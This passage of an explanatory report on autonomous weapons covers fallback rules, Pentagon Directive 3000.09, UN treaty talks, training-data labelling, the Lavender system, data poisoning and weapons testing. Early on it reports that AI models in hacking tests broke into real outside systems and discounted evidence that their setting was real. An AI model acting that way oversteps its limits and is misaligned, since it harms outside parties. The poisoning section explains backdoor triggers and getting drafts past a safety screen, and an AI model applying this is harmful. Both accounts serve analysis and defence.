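- **Return to base.** The drone needs a reliable position to find its way, and the enemy can follow it back to the crew.
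- **Land or self-destruct.** Landing may leave explosives in a field or give the enemy a drone to study. Self-destruction endangers anyone underneath.

An enemy who works out the fallback can also trigger it deliberately. If jamming reliably sends the drones home, it becomes an easy defence, and commanders will want a less restrictive fallback.

These checks can also fail because someone described the setting wrongly at the start. The American AI company Anthropic examined one such failure in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During hacking tests, its Claude language models broke into real outside computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks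 recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

A hacking test differs greatly from a drone flight, but an army could make the same mistake. Suppose a settings file lists a valley as a firing range, so the software skips its checks for civilians there. If the file is wrong, the drones may record plenty of evidence of ordinary life in the valley but use none of it. Cutting the network connection, or leaving the warheads off during an exercise, gives protection even when the description is false.

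### The Pentagon's time-and-area rule

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 makes some of these limits compulsory. A weapon must stay within the intended time and area, and within other relevant environmental and operational constraints. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or request operator input. For weapons that need senior review, officials must verify before formal development begins that the design meets this rule.

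If a tank leaves the permitted area while a drone is approaching it, the drone must break off the attack or ask its operator. If jamming prevents it from asking, it must break off. The rule therefore seems to exclude programming the drone to continue by default when nobody answers.

However, the time-and-area rule doesn't cap the size of the box, because the test is what the commander intended, and that can be a large area. A box of 4,000 square kilometres could satisfy the rule, even though the same density of lookalikes and the same error rate would give 20 expected wrongful attacks, assuming there were enough drones. The law of war and the directive's other requirements would still apply, but they set no maximum area either.

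The directive also tolerates some risk. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this doesn't mean never engaging targets. It gives no figure to compare with the 0.2. But its definition of failure is broad and includes jamming, spoofing and decoys as causes, so the Pentagon can't blame only the enemy if spoofing leads a drone to attack outside its box.

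### A tank formation that scatters

In a hypothetical from Just Security, a swarm arrives 20 minutes after scouts sighted a group of tanks and finds that the tanks have scattered. Whether the swarm is still attacking a "specific target group" matters because it affects whether the swarm counts as semi-autonomous, and semi-autonomous weapons don't need senior review.

A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. If the swarm searched all of it, and lookalikes were as common as before, the expected number of wrongful attacks would rise from 0.2 to about 1.6.

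The swarm is arguably still semi-autonomous. The operator selected particular tanks, and they are the same tanks after they separate. The directive requires the group to be "discrete", which need not mean close together.

The swarm can no longer recognise those particular tanks. It can only look for vehicles of the right type in roughly the right area, and a tank from another enemy unit would match just as well. Attacking that tank would usually be lawful, but no operator selected it. In practice the swarm is now searching for a type of target, which the definition excludes. A geofence doesn't solve this, because it restricts only where the swarm looks, and the software still chooses the tank.

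The directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles supports this stricter reading. It counts them as semi-autonomous when crews use tactics that maximise the chance that only the selected targets are in the seeker's field of search when the seeker switches on. A crew could do this for a column of tanks on an empty road, but it is hard to see how anyone could do it across 314 square kilometres.

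The answer would probably change if a reconnaissance drone had followed each tank and sent its position to the swarm, because the swarm would then be pursuing the tanks the operator chose. Once the swarm loses contact with them, it is sensible to show the operator what it has found and ask for a new selection, or to break off. Just Security adds that it is unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the original target would bear responsibility if the swarm then violated the law. An army that wants its swarms to keep searching could avoid much of this uncertainty by treating them as autonomous from the start and sending them through senior review.

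### The Red Cross proposals

The ICRC, which promotes and helps develop the laws of war, wants limits that don't depend on a commander's intentions. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, summarises the ICRC's 2021 position in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* as a ban on unpredictable systems, a ban on targeting people, and rules to ensure human control over all other systems. For those other systems, the ICRC proposed limiting the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and use around civilians, and requiring supervision.

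The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) offers treaty wording for two of these ideas. The first would ban autonomous weapons that respond to the presence of a person or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups.

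The second would restrict autonomous weapons to things that are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A tank is much less likely to lose that status than a civilian bus, which becomes a military objective while it carries soldiers but may be an ordinary bus again before the weapon strikes.

The tank-hunting drones could comply with both proposals, so the proposals would do little to protect vehicles that look like tanks. The drones' target profile is already restricted to tanks, but the software can mistake a digger for one. The first proposal would, however, ban drones that hunt infantry outright, and an army facing large infantry assaults has an obvious reason to resist that.

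### The UN text of September 2026

Governments negotiate on these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that regulates particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. Decisions need consensus, so any party can block them. A group of governmental experts drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft of December 2025, included limits on types of target and on the duration, area and number of engagements. It also included the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC pointed out that this restriction was missing from the draft report of July 2026.

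The group adopted its final report on 4 September. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, quotes the report as describing a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. Aurel Sari argues in the analysis that the looser wording could cover a sensor merely because it might feed data to an autonomous weapon. In a network where different sensors and programs take turns finding and confirming targets, nobody may be able to tell in advance which components belong to the weapon. It would then be unclear which ones need a geofence or a timer.

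The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report the following week. In the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he lists a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a system's life, and provisions on accountability. People must also be able to understand how a system's use and expected effects vary with circumstances.

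The text became weaker on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that the United States and Russia forced out a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version also lacked the earlier references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Citing the same investigation, the Chinese news agency Xinhua reports in 谭 (2026), *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, that the two countries' delegations each brought roughly ten lawyers to the closed session and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. It adds that the US government had not published its revised Directive 3000.09 by late September, though the deadline had passed.

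Of these losses, the loss of predictability is probably the most serious for setting limits, because a commander can choose a sensible box only by predicting what the drones will do inside it. In September, France pointed out that the report also sets no limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters. If a drone can extend its own timer, the timer is of little use as a limit.

### The November 2026 review conference

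The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. The parties will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

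*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a treaty supporter, describes the last night of the talks. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions", but it left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and by 3:30 neither was in the text. The experts may still draft limits on area or duration, but the mandate no longer requires them to.

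The main positions were already clear at the September meeting, and the United Nations transcript records them in some detail.

| Country | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | Existing law is sufficient, and each state should choose its own methods of human control |
| United States | More expert work on how existing law applies, with voluntary exchanges about national practice |
| India | Continued discussion that neither stigmatises the technology nor impedes legitimate research |
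| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate that everyone can accept |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support, with no call for binding rules |
| France | Open to a mandate to negotiate, but willing to compromise |
| Switzerland | A binding instrument, possibly combined with non-binding parts |
| Austria, Panama, South Africa | A mandate to start negotiations |

In November, Austria and Panama joined Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand in leading the push for a binding protocol. JURIST cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states that support negotiating a binding instrument or, more weakly, are open to it. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts only states that accepted the experts' draft as a basis for negotiations, which rose from 42 to more than 70 in a year.

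Russia and the United States are right that existing law already covers these weapons. The rules on proportionality and precautions would forbid a recklessly large operating area even without a new treaty. But they don't set a numerical limit, so two careful commanders could choose very different ones. A treaty would also struggle to set one, because 40 square kilometres may be harmless in a desert and far too much in a suburb. A limit by category, such as a ban on target profiles that represent people, means the same thing in both places, so the case for binding rules seems stronger for targets than for time and area.

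Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to work outside the CCW. South Africa, South Korea and India had warned in September against splitting the talks between forums, and India stressed that the convention includes the major military powers as well as other states. After the CCW process produced only partial limits on anti-personnel landmines, supporters of a ban left it and completed a treaty in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

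## Choosing, labelling and protecting training data

A rule that limited autonomous weapons to attacking tanks would still rely on software to distinguish a tank from a digger. The software learns the difference from training data, the examples or simulated experience that people choose for it. Someone who leaves ambulances out of that data can alter what a drone attacks without changing its reward, threshold or geofence.

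In *Known Unknowns*, an early study of the problem in military systems for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, Holland Michel (2021) argues that the data a system collects in use must be complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data its developers used. War makes this difficult, because conditions change quickly and enemies try to deceive sensors. He concludes that some failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* gives an example from October 2020, when an executive used a video to show off an algorithm that could supposedly distinguish military from civilian vehicles. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

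If Holland Michel is right, no dataset can cover everything a weapon will encounter. Careful choices about training data can still prevent foreseeable failures, such as mistaking an ambulance for a troop carrier.

Britain has since turned similar conditions into policy. The Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, recommends that teams show their data is relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, and requires them to record where it came from. The cover note calls the policy in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", so a project can fall short of it for now if the team understands the risk and plans how to comply.

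### Collecting the examples

A model can learn patterns specific to the camera, place and season chosen for collecting its training data. JSP 936 says that training data should come from sensors with the same characteristics as those on the finished system. Daylight video, in any quantity, is the wrong training data for a system that will use a heat camera.

Ukraine probably has the largest collection of real combat footage. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that pools video from more than 15,000 drone crews, had gathered two million hours since 2022, its founder Oleksandr Dmitriev told Reuters in December 2024. In early 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukraine would let allies train their models on its battlefield data.

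This footage contains real camouflage, wrecks and jamming that no exercise can reproduce. But it shows Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields, and mostly what the crews chose to look at. A crew hunting tanks doesn't spend long filming a tractor, so tractors may be rarer in the video than in the countryside. An ally preparing to fight in a city or a northern forest would still have to collect its own examples, especially of local civilian vehicles.

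Much military data never reaches an engineer. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) studied how decision-support software could help with ammunition resupply and air planning. They found that access to data was a bigger obstacle than writing the software, because individual units kept much of the necessary data in slides and in spreadsheets of their own design. A team in a hurry will use whatever data it can get, even data collected for a different purpose.

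Provenance is the record of where each example came from and who has changed it. JSP 936 requires this record from collection until the data enters the AI. If a drone starts to confuse fuel lorries with missile launchers, engineers may be able to trace the bad images to one supplier or one week, but only if the record includes those details.

The Cove also proposes telling operators about provenance. A recommended target would carry a flag if the model's training data had an unknown origin or came from a partner, or if the model had recently been updated. The flag wouldn't stop the strike, but it would change the paperwork required and the trigger for a review afterwards.

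### Ambulances, lookalikes and surrender

A classifier can choose only among the labels it has. In a common design, the scores for all labels add up to 1. If the labels are "tank", "lorry" and "empty ground", the model has to divide its score among those three when an armoured ambulance drives past, and it will give most of the score to "tank" because of the vehicle's tracks and armour. Engineers can add a label for "other", but the model learns that label from examples too, and pictures of cows and parked cars won't teach it much about ambulances.

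The most valuable extra examples are therefore things that look like a target but that nobody may attack, which engineers call hard negatives. For the tank-hunting drone, these include diggers, tractors and armoured ambulances. A few hundred pictures of them can improve the model more than many thousands of pictures of empty fields, because they help it learn to distinguish targets from similar-looking things.

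The ambulances in the training data also need to vary. If they all have a bright red cross, the model may learn to recognise the cross instead of the vehicle. It could then attack an ambulance whose cross is covered in mud, and spare a tank on which the enemy has painted a cross.

Examples of surrender are harder to collect. The law protects soldiers who clearly show that they want to surrender and those left defenceless by wounds, but there is little footage of either. A single frame may not show whether a man is raising his hands to surrender or to throw a grenade, so the model needs short sequences, many of which a team would have to stage with actors. Australian researchers argued for such examples in 2018 under the name "minimally-just autonomy". The Cove describes this as an ethical floor, a set of protected objects and surrender signals that a system must learn to avoid.

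Even a large set of staged surrenders will miss cases. A model trained on the usual gesture, with both hands up, may not recognise surrender by a man who can lift only one arm. This seems a good argument not only for collecting better data but also for keeping people out of target profiles altogether, as the Red Cross proposes.

### Labels

Annotators need written instructions, which often cover questions that officers and lawyers should decide. If the instructions are to label a burnt-out hull as a tank, drones trained on those labels will waste warheads on wrecks. If the instructions are to label any lorry near the front as military, the model will classify a farmer's lorry as military too once the front moves. An annotator looking at a roof from above can't know what is inside, but most labelling tools still require them to choose a label.

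Teams usually check labels by giving the same images to two annotators. The raw agreement rate can mislead when targets are rare. Suppose each annotator labels 5 percent of objects as targets. Even if both chose at random, they would agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of the objects. If they actually agree on 92 percent, a project manager who saw only that figure would probably approve the labels, even though it is only about 16 percent of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

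When annotators disagree, many teams take a majority vote. Two votes for "combatant" and one for "civilian" then become "combatant" in the training data, with no record of the disagreement. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the majority label in this example is the opposite of what the law requires. Engineers can instead keep the split and train the model towards a score of two thirds for "combatant", or send the image to someone with more information.

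In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, opened a competition for labelling work worth up to $708 million. That year it also began a pilot scheme to accredit computer-vision models through a common evaluation. Common standards are useful because one set of labels can affect many people. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2025 the NGA's director counted 20,000 active users of Maven Smart System, the main US decision-support system for targeting. But an accreditor who uses the same labelling instructions as the developer will repeat any mistakes in them.

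### How rare the targets are

Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of targets and wrongly flags 2 percent of other objects. If *b* is the share of objects that are targets, the share of its alarms that are right is

0.95*b*/(0.95*b* + 0.02(1 − *b*))

The table applies this to 10,000 objects.

| Share that are targets | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
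| 1 in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5 | about 200 | 5% |

The detector is the same in every row. Its developers could test it on a collection in which half the pictures show tanks and truthfully report that 98 percent of its alarms were right. If a commander used it in a valley where one vehicle in a hundred was a tank, about two in three of its alarms would be wrong.

The mix of examples in training also affects the scores. Engineers often deliberately over-represent rare objects, and JSP 936 suggests considering this. If only one object in 1,000 is a tank, a model that always answers "not a tank" is right 99.9 percent of the time but never finds a tank. Training it on equal numbers of tanks and other objects solves that problem but inflates the scores for tanks.

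To correct a score from a model trained on equal numbers of targets and other objects, engineers convert it to odds and multiply by the real ratio of targets to other objects. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. If one object in 100 is a target, the real ratio is 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are even and the drone's score means a 50 percent chance that the object is a tank. For a true 99 percent chance, the threshold on the uncorrected score would have to be about 0.9999. The correction assumes that tanks and tractors look the same in the field as they did in training. It also assumes that somebody has a decent estimate of how common tanks are in the valley, and that estimate may be wrong within a day.

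### Synthetic data, storage and updates

When real examples are scarce, engineers can make artificial ones with a graphics program, which can show a tank in snow from every angle and label each image perfectly. JSP 936 advises care with such images, because a model may rely on different features from those a person would notice. If all the surrendering soldiers are computer-generated and all the fighting ones are real, the model may learn to recognise computer graphics rather than surrender. Engineers can check for this by training a second model to tell the generated images from the real ones. If it does so easily, the first model could be using the same clues. Generating images of some of the fighting soldiers too would make those clues less useful.

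Once the data is in storage, a team needs to know that nobody has altered it. A common method is to calculate a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file. Comparing hashes can reveal later tampering, but not a label that was already wrong when the team calculated the first hash. Classification also limits how many outside experts can check the data or the model for mistakes, because under JSP 936 a model built from classified data takes at least the same classification as the data.

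Armies also have to update the data, because the enemy changes its equipment. If engineers retrain the drone only on pictures of tanks with new anti-drone cages, it can become worse at recognising ambulances or tanks without cages, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Engineers usually mix old examples with the new ones to prevent this, and JSP 936 requires tests of both old and new behaviour after an update. Reference data, the records a system looks up in use, also goes out of date, and outdated records are a suspected factor in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

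### Lavender

Labels and base rates are central to the argument over Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the news site Local Call. The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023.

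According to these sources, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of being a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for the same characteristics in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. Its examples of suspicious characteristics include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and frequently changing phones or addresses, though many civilians also change phones and addresses during a war.

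Human Rights Watch (2024) studied a 2023 presentation by a Unit 8200 officer and believes the tool presented was Lavender or a system with the same underlying technology. The tool used positive-unlabelled learning, in which analysts label some people "militant" but nobody "civilian". If analysts have labelled a quarter of all militants, someone who is certainly a militant has a one-in-four chance of carrying the label, so the model should give that person a score of about 0.25. Engineers can multiply the score by four to recover the probability that a person is a militant.

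The correction works only if the known militants are a fair sample of all militants. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. said that Israel hadn't routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The known examples therefore probably overrepresented more senior militants, while the army mainly used Lavender to find junior ones.

The labels were also loose, according to a source who had worked with the team that trained the system. He said the training data for "Hamas operative" included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A hypothetical example shows why this bothered him. Suppose 1,000 people have phone records like those of emergency workers, and 20 of them are fighters. With correct labels, the model should learn that this pattern means a 2 percent chance of being a fighter. If someone also labels 280 civil defence workers in the group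 as operatives, the model will learn 30 percent and apply that figure to anyone with similar phone records.

About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists. The sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak, so a 10 percent error rate would mean about 3,700 mistakes. The Lieber Institute at West Point also writes that thousands of civilians may have been misidentified. Because nearly all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were not militants, a false-alarm rate of about 0.16 percent, which is very good by engineering standards, would be enough to produce 3,700 mistakes.

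The true error rate could have been higher. The sample measured accuracy at one threshold, and B. said officers attacked at a lower one on days when they ran short of targets. He added that the definition of an operative was sometimes broader, and that Lavender then marked police officers and civil defence staff. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition as those who labelled the training data, they would have counted some of these mistakes as correct.

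Human checks might have caught these errors, but B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. This check could reveal that Lavender had marked a woman by mistake, but not that a man had been given a militant's phone. B. said handed-on phones caused most of the errors. The sources also said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative and usually attacked these men at home, so one wrong label could lead to a family being killed. They said the mass attacks on junior operatives later stopped.

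A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald, describes more varied checks. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommended target. Before the war, two pieces of intelligence from human sources had to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the army cut this to one when the war began. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with no confirmation at all. Former commanders also described an internal audit which found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misinterpreted slang. For example, Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish this from talk about fruit. Unit 8200 had also cut its Arabic specialists, the people best placed to correct such errors.

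The Israeli military rejects the central claims. In a statement it last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence, and as "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". IDF rules forbid relying on the database alone to identify a target. A trained analyst must make the identification, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander must decide on each strike after assessing the expected civilian harm. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise and reduce errors.

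Some of this conflict may reflect a difference between rules and practice. The IDF describes what its procedures require, and the sources describe what they say units did in the early weeks, so both could be accurate. The Post's account of the army relaxing a confirmation rule fits this reading. The disagreement over what Lavender is seems harder to resolve. A database doesn't need a threshold, but the Unit 8200 officer said in his 2023 presentation, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". He also insisted that people make the final decision. To resolve this, independent researchers would need the training labels and the records of the sample check, and the IDF has published neither.

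Checks after a strike could have improved the labels. IEMed (2025), the yearbook of a Mediterranean policy institute, lists the lack of such checks among the concerns about Israel's targeting systems, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting the model while it was in use. Without an independent finding about who died, an army cannot learn that a label was wrong. If it also records everyone it attacks as a militant and trains the next version of the model on those records, each person wrongly attacked becomes a training example of a militant.

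### Poisoned data

An enemy may also be able to plant training examples that change how a model behaves, which is called data poisoning. One form creates a backdoor, so that the model works normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. For instance, an enemy could post pictures of its tanks with a yellow triangle on the side and captions that call them farm machinery. If a developer collects these pictures for training, the drone may detect ordinary tanks but ignore any with a triangle. Normal tests won't reveal this, because none of the test pictures has a triangle.

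Checking captions would catch that attack but not every attack. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes "clean label" attacks, in which the poisoned example's label must look correct to a human reviewer. The attacker changes the content instead, perhaps too slightly for the reviewer to notice.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), by researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, reports that about 250 documents were enough to poison language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The researchers trained the models on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker must control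 some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

If each document had 1,000 tokens, the poison in the largest dataset would be about one token in a million. Random inspection would almost certainly miss it. A filter that removed 99 percent of poisoned documents would still leave 250 if the attacker had planted 25,000. However, the backdoor in the main experiment only made the models produce gibberish, and a subtler one, such as one that made them play down reports about one army's bridges, might need more examples. The experiment is also weak evidence about image classifiers.

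Screening and dilution, the obvious defences, may both be weaker than they look. An attacker who can test drafts against a safety screen could keep rewriting them until some pass, perhaps by disguising the harmful behaviour as fiction. An army also can't assume that mixing in plenty of good data makes a doubtful dataset safe, because the 250 documents worked about as well in the largest datasets as in the smallest.

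Controlling who can add data is probably more dependable than searching for poisoned data afterwards. JSP 936 requires teams to analyse the security of their training data because poisoning can cause unsafe behaviour. A team can accept images only from known sensors, keep each supplier's data separate, and retrain the model without each supplier's data in turn to see whether its behaviour changes. This retraining is affordable for a small image classifier but far too expensive for a large language model. For either, the comparison reveals poisoning only if the tests happen to include the input that triggers the unsafe behaviour.

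### Models trained on data the military never saw

Most armies buy or download language models instead of training their own. Companies train these models on trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public internet, where anyone can post 250 poisoned documents. The buyer usually can't inspect the training data, and its right to demand access depends on the contract.

JSP 936 requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all data used in training and testing, including data from third parties. Hardly any general-purpose model could meet this requirement as written. The policy acknowledges that this is difficult for commercial and open-source components, and requires suppliers to make compelling arguments for confidence in the resulting system. It doesn't specify what would make an argument compelling when nobody has read most of the data.

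The military can still fine-tune the model on its own reports, choose the documents that the model consults in use, and have lawyers write examples in which the right answer is to refuse or to ask for more evidence. This can improve the model's behaviour on tasks like those in the examples. It may not remove a backdoor, because the new examples are unlikely to contain the trigger. It also can't show what assumptions the model learned earlier about which neighbourhoods are dangerous or what a militant's messages look like, and these may affect its answers when the military's own documents don't cover the question.

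Comparing answers from several models gives some protection, but less than it seems to if the companies all collected the same web pages. A stronger precaution is to limit what the answers can affect. If a model with an unknown history drafts an ammunition resupply plan, staff can check the plan against stock records before sending any lorries. But if it ranks people by how likely they are to be militants, staff may have no comparable record to check against. JSP 936 says teams must not adopt AI where the risks left over from the assurance process are too great, and that rule seems to apply to ranking people with such a model.

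## Testing before deployment

To find out whether a tank-hunting drone will spare an armoured ambulance, its engineers have to show it such ambulances and record what it does. They can't tell by looking through its training pictures or reading its model's weights.

Testing includes verification, which means checking the drone against its specification. If the specification forbids attacks outside a geofence, testers fly the drone to the boundary and try to make it accept a command to attack beyond it. Validation means checking that the specification itself is right. A drone specified to attack only tracked vehicles with turrets can pass every verification test and still be little use to a commander whose enemy has switched to armoured lorries.

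Developmental testing is meant to find faults while engineers are still building the drone and can fix them cheaply. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary crews use the finished drone against troops who hide, jam the link and set out decoys. It tests both the drone and how well the crew understands what is on the screen.

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires testing for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, whichever purchasing route a programme takes. Verification and validation must include repeated cyber testing. Developmental and operational tests must be realistic and include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". If the weapon uses AI, the tests must also confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data. The Pentagon's research chief oversees developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational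 testing. The officials who approve autonomous weapons check the test plans before formal development and the results before fielding.

The directive calls for a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement" but doesn't specify how many tests are enough. It makes the research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. More detailed guidance includes the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. But a weapon will encounter far more situations than testers can stage, whatever procedures they follow.

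### What 300 clean trials support

Suppose testers show the drone 300 tractors, diggers and ambulances, one at a time, and it attacks none of them. If *p* is its true chance of wrongly attacking each one, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers look for the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

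*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system completes *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which is 1 percent for 300 trials and 0.1 percent for 3,000. The true rate may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a team that sees one wrongful attack needs roughly 475 trials to support the same 1 percent bound.

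Even an error rate of 1 percent for each lookalike meant an 18 percent chance of at least one wrongful attack on each mission in the box of 40 square kilometres with 20 lookalikes. Reducing that chance to 1 percent would require an error rate of about 0.05 percent for each lookalike, and testers would need about 6,000 encounters without an error to support that figure. Few armies have a range where they can stage that many different encounters with farm machinery.

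### Why the bound can be too optimistic

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and a fair sample of what the drone will meet in war, but neither assumption is usually true.

If testers film ten passes over each of 30 vehicles, the 300 trials are not independent, because a drone that recognises a digger on the first pass will probably recognise it on the next nine. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of trials, *n*, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per vehicle and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent.

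Failures can also be correlated in use, because every drone in a fleet runs the same model. If ten drones meet an unfamiliar type of ambulance, they may well all make the same mistake, whereas ten human gunners might each make a different one. An average failure rate does not reflect this risk.

Distribution shift is harder to correct for. If only 30 of the 300 trials took place in fog, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog is about 10 percent, whatever the overall figure is. If none took place in snow, the trials give no bound for snow, and adding more trials in clear weather doesn't help in either case.

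An enemy who adapts makes testing even less reliable, because the enemy chooses the conditions the drone faces. Suppose one decoy design in a thousand fools the drone. Testers who pick designs at random will measure a failure rate of 0.1 percent. But an enemy who captures a drone can test designs against its software in a workshop, and 3,000 tries give a 95 percent chance of finding one that works. The enemy then builds only that design, and the drone fails nearly every time it encounters that decoy.

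The White House memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, requires both reliability and robustness. It defines reliability as the ability to perform without failure "under given conditions", and robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Failure-free trials on a test range are reasonable evidence of reliability, but there is no equivalent of the 3/*n* bound for robustness.

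### Simulation, red teams and retesting

Simulation is the obvious way to run large numbers of test missions. A computer can run 3,000 overnight, with snow in half of them and no risk to anyone. But the resulting bound applies to the drone's failure rate in the simulator. If the simulated smoke is too thin, or the simulated tractors all look alike, 3,000 runs without a failure may be weaker evidence than 50 real ones.

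Testers can measure part of this gap by flying a few dozen real missions, recreating them in the simulator and comparing the results. If the simulator predicts that the drone will detect a tank at 900 metres and the real drone detects it at 500, the simulated results need correcting. Testing in a different simulator from the one used for training also helps, because a drone that has learned to exploit a flaw in the training simulator will keep doing well there.

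Red-teaming is more useful against an adaptive enemy. A red team tries to make the system fail, for example by painting a tank, faking a navigation signal or driving a tractor in formation with armoured vehicles. Its results give engineers specific failures to fix, but not a failure rate, because the team deliberately looks for the worst cases. A red team that finds nothing provides some reassurance, but how much depends on its skill, the time it had and how much it knew about the system.

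When engineers fix failures found in testing, they often retrain the model, and the old test results no longer describe the new version. Retraining a model to land better can make it worse at recognizing targets, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In ordinary software, by contrast, a programmer who edits the landing code can be fairly sure that the target recognition code hasn't changed. Engineers check for forgetting through regression testing, which means rerunning the old tests on the new version, including every case that an earlier version got wrong.

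Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate testing of any change made to a weapon after its initial operational test, to ensure that critical safety features haven't degraded. This testing must use automated tools and simulation wherever feasible. Testers must also look for new operating states, such as a mode for searching without a radio link. If the possible transitions between states change, the whole system may need another operational test.

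Describing a system by its states and transitions suits conventional software better than learned behaviour. A retrained drone can keep the same states (searching, tracking, attacking) and the same transitions between them, but now move from tracking to attacking when it sees a combine harvester. The general rule still applies, because retraining changes the system, but the list of states would not show that a full retest was needed.

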